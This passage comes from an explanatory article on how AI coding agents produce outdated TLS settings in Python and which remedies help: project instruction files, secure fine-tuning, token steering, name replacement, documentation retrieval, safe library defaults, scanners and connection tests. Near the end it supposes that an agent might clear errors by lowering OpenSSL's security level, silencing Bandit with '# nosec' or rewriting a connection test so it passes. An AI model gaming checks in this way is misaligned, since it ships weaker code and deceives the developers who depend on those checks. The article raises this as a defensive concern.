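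Other studies also found little effect from project files, though they didn't test security rules like these. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that Gloaguen and colleagues found such files didn't significantly improve agents' success at programming tasks and raised costs by more than 20%. In a small test, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller found that even files with arguments against defensive checks changed the share of secure code by no more than eight percentage points in either direction (*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, 2026).

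An instruction file also can't enforce its own rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) describes `CLAUDE.md` as shaping what the model attempts, while separate permission settings control what the software allows.

### Asking for a safe TLS version

A reminder about security should help most with choices like the TLS version, because the safe option has a well-known name, current models have learned about it, and the change usually takes one line. But someone has to think to ask, and few developers in the Copilot experiment did. The freelancers whom Yardim and colleagues hired mostly neglected password security unless explicitly told to address it.

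| Approach | Who has to remember | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off request | The developer, every time | From a 4-point gain (Blain and Noiseux) to 62 points (Xu and colleagues) | People seldom ask |
| Standing file | Whoever writes the file, once | Similar text works in prompts (Andročec), but no benefit is proven for files | Rules can conflict with the task |
| Separate review | Nobody, if the tool starts it automatically | Agents found 64–76% of their own flaws when asked (Sun and colleagues) | Unknown rate of false alarms |

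The approaches can be combined, and the same wording could serve for all of them. Since specific warnings generally worked better than general ones for Xu and colleagues, a rule for a Python project might read:

```text
For TLS clients, use ssl.create_default_context().
Accept TLS 1.2 or later, and do not pin a single version.
Keep certificate validation and hostname verification on.
Follow these rules even where existing code does not.
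If a server needs an exception, ask first.
```

The fourth line is there because agents tend to copy unsafe code from the same project. The last line gives the agent a way to handle an old device without breaking the connection or silently lowering the minimum version. No experiment has tested this wording.

For a review, the developer or the tool can turn the rules into questions, such as which TLS versions the program accepts and where it verifies the hostname. These questions are harder to ignore than "Is this code secure?", and a person can check the answers against the code. Someone also needs to be responsible for updating the rules, because a file that still recommends TLS 1.2 after that version is withdrawn would become a source of outdated code.

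## What else keeps insecure defaults out of finished software?

Stopping an outdated TLS version after a model has written it is easier than preventing the model from writing it. A library can refuse the old version, a scanner can find its name in the code, and a test can check that the finished program rejects it. These safeguards work whatever the model writes, though each has gaps. Training a model on secure code or steering its choice of tokens makes insecure options less likely, but the model still writes some. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on TLS versions, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of weakness.

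### Training on secure code

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. To make a model more secure, researchers often use pairs of programs that do the same job, one vulnerable and one safe, and train the model to prefer the safe one. This helps counteract the many old examples in the original training data.

*CoGate* (2026) describes two early methods. SVEN (2023) leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and learns two sets of numbers called prefix vectors, one that pushes the model toward secure code and one that pushes it toward vulnerable code. SafeCoder (2024) mixes security examples into the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

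Researchers had usually measured security on one set of tasks and working code on another. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) measured both on the same programs and found that methods meant to make generated code secure often did so by breaking it. On one set of tasks, a DeepSeek model had written 146 programs that worked but contained a flaw. With SVEN, one of these methods, 69 of them lost the flaw but stopped working, about three-quarters of those because the vulnerable code was missing. SVEN also broke 59% of the programs that had been both working and secure. An empty function contains no outdated TLS version, so a scanner will pass it. A developer would soon notice that the function does nothing, but a published security score might not reflect that.

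A newer experiment had better results. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 54 secure examples per programming language and scored the results by adding up the severity ratings of all the flaws found. The table compares fine-tuning with their best prompting method, in which the model first writes its own security instructions.

| Reduction in total severity | Fine-tuning | Best prompting method |
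|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.8% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 75.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.8% | 52.8% |

The number of programs with at least one flaw fell less, by 63–68%. More importantly, the training examples were secure completions of the same ten unfinished programs used in the test. The experiment shows that a few dozen examples can teach a model the answers to known problems, but not that it will avoid other flaws. This may be enough for TLS, because the correct setup is known and short, but none of the ten programs tested TLS settings.

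Developers can't fine-tune every model either. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 when the researchers last checked in November 2026. A fine-tuned model also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to remove deprecated functions from the original training data, because each new deprecation would require cleaning the data and retraining the model.

### Steering the choice of tokens

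Other methods steer the model as it generates code. In co-decoding, a small model trained on security runs alongside the main one and makes it more likely to choose safer tokens. CodeGuard+ changes the decoder to favor tokens that lead to secure code and adds hints to the prompt, such as the name of a safe function.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, combined fine-tuning with steering. During training, their system keeps a security score for every token. The score rises when the token appears in secure code and falls when it appears in vulnerable code. When a prompt arrives, a small analyzer rates how secure it looks, and the system adjusts the model's raw score for each possible next token:

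```text
new score = model's score + (1 − prompt's rating) × token's security score
```

The rating runs from 0 to 1 and the security score from −1 to 1. In one example, steering made the model less likely to write `f`, which starts a Python string that can insert a user's input into a command, and more likely to write `subprocess`, a safer library for running commands.

The following averages for five open models come from Huang and colleagues' results and count only programs that both worked and were secure.

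| Method | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 61.0% |
| Unmodified model | 63.8% |
| Plain security instruction | 66.0% |
| SVEN | 67.0% |
| CodeGuard+ | 71.5% |
| DeepGuard | 74.8% |

DeepGuard had the best average, though CodeGuard+ beat it on two of the five models. SVEN did barely better than an instruction in the prompt.

On one model, Seed-Coder 8B, DeepGuard raised the rate from 61.8% to 80.7%. With steering switched off, the rate was 61.5%, so fine-tuning alone did not improve it. But steering made the model worse at general programming tasks. It solved 72.1% of them with steering and 79.6% without it, compared with 77.4% for the unmodified model.

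This kind of steering suits TLS versions badly. The old version may differ from the new one only by a closing parenthesis in place of `_2`, and a parenthesis isn't insecure in general. The adjustment is also limited in strength. The security scores of two tokens can differ by at most 2, which changes the odds between them by a factor of at most e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, when sampling at temperature 1. In the invented legacy file from earlier, the old option had odds of 10 to 4:

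```text
(10 / 4) / 7.4 ≈ 0.34, or odds of 0.34 : 1
0.34 / (0.34 + 1) ≈ 25%
```

Steering at full strength would reduce the probability that the model writes the old option from 71% to 25%, but if that probability started at 99%, it would only fall to about 93%. Huang and colleagues also note that their method needs access to a model's internals, so developers who use a closed commercial model can't add it themselves.

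### Replacing deprecated names

Wang and colleagues tested a more targeted approach on deprecated Python functions. A program compares each completion with a list of old functions and their replacements. If it finds an old one, it can correct the line in two ways:

- **Replacement:** It deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name and lets the model finish the line.
- **Comment:** It adds a comment saying that the function is deprecated and naming the new one, then has the model write the line again.

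The researchers tried both on cases where a model had written the old function even though the preceding code was current. In the table, "Fixed" means the new completion used the new function, and "Exact" means it essentially matched the original developer's line.

| Model | Replacement: fixed | Replacement: exact | Comment: fixed | Comment: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
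| CodeGen 2B | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not possible | Not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

Replacement worked better for all six open models, but it requires control over decoding, which users of GPT-3.5 don't have. Its failures mostly came from what the model wrote after the inserted text. In one case, the program inserted the correct name `tf.saved_model.load`, and the model continued with `_meta_graph_def`, producing a call to the wrong function. In other cases, the model used the right function with the wrong arguments. The exact-match rates probably understate accuracy, since a correct line can differ from the developer's.

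An old TLS constant is easier to replace than most functions because the list of names is short and the arguments don't have to change. But changing `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` to `PROTOCOL_TLS_CLIENT` turns on certificate validation without loading any trusted certificates, so the connection fails until the program loads some. A developer in a hurry might respond by turning validation off. Replacing the whole call with `ssl.create_default_context()` avoids this because it also loads the system's trusted certificates. A list of old names can't catch a missing line, such as the one that turns on hostname verification in Java.

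### Supplying current documentation

Wang and colleagues also suggest retrieval, in which a tool finds relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt. This works with any model. The current Python documentation is a good source for TLS because its client example uses `create_default_context()`, which, according to the page, returns secure default settings.

The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the tests by Ashik and colleagues described earlier measured whether programs ran and did not check whether they were secure. More programs ran with full documentation than with a short note about the change, but about a third still failed.

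Retrieval can fail because an agent that writes `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` may get no error to prompt it to check the documentation. Supplying the relevant page whenever a program imports `ssl` would avoid relying on the agent to search.

The documentation can also be wrong. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2 no longer available* (2026), a user reported that Python 3.15 lacked this constant although its built-in help still listed it. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, confirmed that the help was outdated and advised against trusting it on this point. A tool that retrieved the outdated help would lead a model to write code that crashes.

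### Safe defaults and removed options

A safe library default protects every program that omits the setting, whether a person or a model wrote it. It also makes the model's task easier, because the shortest common call is then correct.

The best evidence comes from the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, which involved TLS. With or without Copilot, the developers almost always got certificate validation right, which Java does automatically, and always missed the hostname check, which is optional. If Java's plain sockets verified hostnames by default, most of those programs would probably have done so too.

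Common libraries and platforms now also set a minimum TLS version. This protects programs that specify no version, and it can keep a program that specifies an old version from using it. But a program can lower OpenSSL's security level with one line of code, and an old runtime may have no minimum.

OpenSSL 4 went further and removed the functions that restrict a connection to one protocol version, from SSL 3 to TLS 1.2. Stinner explains in the Red Hat report that constants such as `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` don't exist when Python 3.15 uses that release. The line of code that opens this article would then stop the program with an error before it contacted any server. A developer or agent can't overlook that error as they might a low security setting, which can go unnoticed for years.

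Removal also breaks programs that were safe. `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` was removed too, although the IETF still allows TLS 1.2 and programs can still negotiate it in other ways. If the new library can't communicate with an organization's old devices, the organization may keep the whole program on an old runtime and miss every other security fix. It's safer to move the old connection into a small separate program and upgrade the rest.

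Removing the version-specific constants doesn't prevent a program from setting `minimum_version` too low, because that is a separate setting. Python's deprecation warnings help here. According to the Python documentation, using deprecated constants produces a warning, and since Python 3.10 this has included the old values of `minimum_version`. Python normally hides many such warnings, but a team can turn them into errors when it runs its tests:

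```text
python -W error::DeprecationWarning -m pytest
```

The test run then fails when the program selects an old TLS version, even if it reads that setting from a configuration file. This check works only if the tests run that part of the program, and unrelated deprecations will also cause failures until someone fixes or exempts them.

### What a scanner recognizes

A hard-coded old TLS version is one of the easier security faults for static analysis to catch, because a scanner can find it by name without following data through the program, as it must for cross-site scripting. Bandit, a scanner for Python, has a list of bad names that includes `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` and `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_1`. It checks whether a function call passes one of them as an argument named `ssl_version` or `method`.

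The table shows how Bandit treats several lines, according to Bandit's published source code.

| Python code | Bandit's warning |
|---|---|
| `ssl.wrap_socket(s, ssl_version=ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1)` | High severity |
| `def connect(version=ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1):` | Medium severity |
| `ssl.wrap_socket(s)` | Low severity |
| `ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1)` | None |
| `ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1` | None |
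| `ssl.SSLContext()` | None |

Bandit misses the fourth line, this article's running example, because the line passes the constant without naming the argument. It misses the fifth because the rule examines function calls and definitions, and setting a minimum version is neither. Bandit's check for unset versions covers only `ssl.wrap_socket`, which Python deprecated in 3.7 and removed in 3.12.

CodeQL's rule is broader. The help page for CodeQL's insecure-version rule lists `SSLContext` with an old version among the calls it flags. The rule also considers whether the program restricts the allowed versions before it opens a connection. A team that uses only Bandit can cover the main gaps with a text search:

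```text
grep -rnE 'PROTOCOL_(SSLv[23]|TLSv1(_1)?)\b|TLSVersion\.(SSLv3|TLSv1(_1)?)\b' .
```

This finds the old names wherever they appear, including in comments and in tests that use them on purpose. It doesn't match `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` or the misleadingly named `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`.

### What scanners miss

A scanner that searches code for the names of outdated TLS versions can't find a version that the code doesn't name. If a program reads its TLS version from a configuration file or an environment variable, the Python source may contain only something like `settings.tls_version`. If no version is set, the version used depends on the runtime, which the scanner usually doesn't know. The scanner then has to either warn about code that may be safe or ignore code that may be unsafe.

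Before their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a scanner known for its precision, on Java code. It didn't detect the relevant JSSE misuses effectively, so two researchers reviewed every program by hand. Mousavi and colleagues don't say which of the three TLS faults in their study CryptoGuard missed.

Scanners also disagree widely about other weaknesses. Dai and colleagues ran three scanners on the same programs, which a Qwen model with SafeCoder had written. CodeQL found no flaw in 98.8% of them, Bandit in 74.8% and Bearer in 65.4%. Bearer's most common finding was weak cryptography, the category that includes old TLS versions, but some of those findings may be harmless uses of old hash functions.

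The researchers also checked a small sample of programs from another model by hand and found 21 with vulnerabilities:

| Tool | Vulnerable programs found, of 21 | Safe programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama found every vulnerable program only because it flagged everything, so its answers didn't distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones. Newer models may do much better. The sample covers many kinds of weakness, and a scanner that misses most of them could still reliably recognize `PROTOCOL_TLSv1`. But a clean scan is weak evidence that the rest of the program is secure, as CodeQL's failure to find any genuine problem in the Rust study also suggests.

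Using two scanners catches more weaknesses than using one, though their findings overlap. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared CodeQL with another scanner, Semgrep. On average, about two-thirds of the weaknesses found in a program were reported by both tools, and only one tool reported the rest.

### Checkers age too

CodeQL recommends replacing old constants with `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2`, which Python has deprecated. The page for CodeQL's rule on unset versions gives the same advice. That constant no longer exists on Python 3.15 with OpenSSL 4, so a developer who follows the advice there ends up with a program that doesn't start. The help pages also show a better solution, `create_default_context()` with an explicit `minimum_version`, but only further down.

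Bandit's list of insecure protocol versions has also needed updating. The rule dates from version 0.9.0, but Bandit added TLS 1.1 only in version 1.7.5, so until then a program pinned to TLS 1.1 passed without a warning. Scanners that recommend TLS 1.2 will need a similar update once that version is withdrawn.

### A test that expects refusal

A connection test avoids many of these problems because it examines what the program does on the network. To test a server, a client that offers only TLS 1.0 tries to connect, and the test passes if the server refuses:

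```python
def test_server_refuses_tls_1_0():
    ctx = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLS_CLIENT)
    ctx.check_hostname = False              # this test is only about
    ctx.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_NONE         # the protocol version
    ctx.set_ciphers("DEFAULT:@SECLEVEL=0")  # allow the test to offer TLS 1.0
    ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1
    ctx.maximum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1
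    with socket.create_connection((HOST, PORT)) as sock:
        with pytest.raises(ssl.SSLError, match="ALERT_PROTOCOL_VERSION"):
            ctx.wrap_socket(sock, server_hostname=HOST)
```

The last two lines check for the specific alert that a server must send when it rejects a version. Without that check, an insecure server would appear safe if the test machine's own OpenSSL couldn't offer TLS 1.0, because the connection would fail on the test machine. With the check, the test fails in that case and someone has to find out why. The test deliberately uses deprecated settings, so it needs an exemption from any rule that forbids them.

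For a client, the roles are reversed. The test starts several small servers and checks how the client responds to each:

| Test server | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Accepts only TLS 1.0 | Refuse |
| Has a certificate from no trusted authority | Refuse |
| Has a trusted certificate for another hostname | Refuse |
| Has a current TLS version and the right certificate | Connect |

The last case is needed because a client that can't connect to anything would pass the other three. The third case would have caught the missing hostname checks in the Copilot experiment.

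These tests find pins, low minimum versions and values from configuration files. Their main limitation is that their results apply only to the machine they run on. A program may refuse TLS 1.0 on a developer's new laptop and accept it on an old server, so the tests should run on the same system image that the team deploys. If another machine handles encryption for the server, the test has to connect to that machine. The argument for these tests is based on how TLS works; no experiment has measured how many faults they prevent.

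### One line through every stage

Suppose a model is about to write `ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1)` or the less noticeable `ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1`. The table traces each line from the model to the network.

| Stage | Pinned to TLS 1.0 | Minimum set to TLS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or steered model | Perhaps less likely | Perhaps less likely |
| List of deprecated names | Replaced if listed | Replaced if listed |
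| Bandit | Missed | Missed |
| CodeQL | Flagged | Probably flagged |
| Tests with deprecation warnings as errors, Python 3.10 or later | Stopped | Stopped |
| Python 3.15 with OpenSSL 4 | Stopped, because the name doesn't exist | Not stopped by the removal |
| Python 3.10 or later with OpenSSL 3, usual settings | Handshake fails | Connects over TLS 1.2 or 1.3 |
| Old runtime | Can connect over TLS 1.0 | Can connect over TLS 1.0 |
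| Connection test on the old runtime | Caught | Caught |

The pinned line is unlikely to reach users on a current system. It is most likely to survive in an old project on an old runtime, where the surrounding code also makes a model most likely to write it. The newest library defaults don't protect such a project, and Bandit misses the line, so catching it requires a broader scanner rule, a text search or a connection test.

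### When agents write most of the code

When agents write most of the code, people read less of it, so remedies that depend on someone noticing a problem become weaker. Agents normally react to every failed test or missing name, so remedies that produce an error keep working and may work better. These include removed constants, deprecation warnings turned into errors, scanner rules that block a change, and connection tests.

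Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested automatic correction with four Claude models. Each wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, ten times per setup. A reviewing model then listed the weaknesses it saw, and the first model revised its code. This reduced the findings of CodeQL and Bandit by 42%. When the first model also received the two scanners' own findings, the reduction was 57%:

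| Model | Findings per program at first | After revision with scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Revision helped weaker first drafts more, and the models ended up with similar results. However, the same scanners supplied the findings and graded the revisions, so the 57% partly measures how well a model can pass a scan. The grading also didn't cover whether the program still worked, which matters because SVEN often removed flaws by breaking the code. Depending on the model and setup, 15–22% of the revisions introduced at least one new kind of finding. An automatic repair therefore needs another scan and a full set of tests before anyone accepts it. None of the tasks targeted outdated cryptography or TLS.

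An agent may also clear an error by weakening the code's security or the checks on it. It could respond to a failed handshake by lowering OpenSSL's security level, add the comment `# nosec`, which silences Bandit on that line, or change the connection test so that it passes. For TLS, this risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. A team can guard against it by keeping the scanner's settings and the connection tests in files that an agent can't change without a person's approval. The team can also easily search the code for shortcuts such as `SECLEVEL=0`, `CERT_NONE` and `# nosec`.

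Cleaning up existing code also becomes more valuable. If agents copy old TLS settings as they copied the memory flaws that Sun and colleagues studied, removing old constants from a project also removes the examples they would copy.

The remaining exceptions need to be easy to recognize. If a program must connect to an old device, the team can put that connection in a separate function with its own TLS settings, a comment naming the device, and a review date. The scanner can then ignore that function, while the connection tests confirm that the rest of the program still refuses TLS 1.0.
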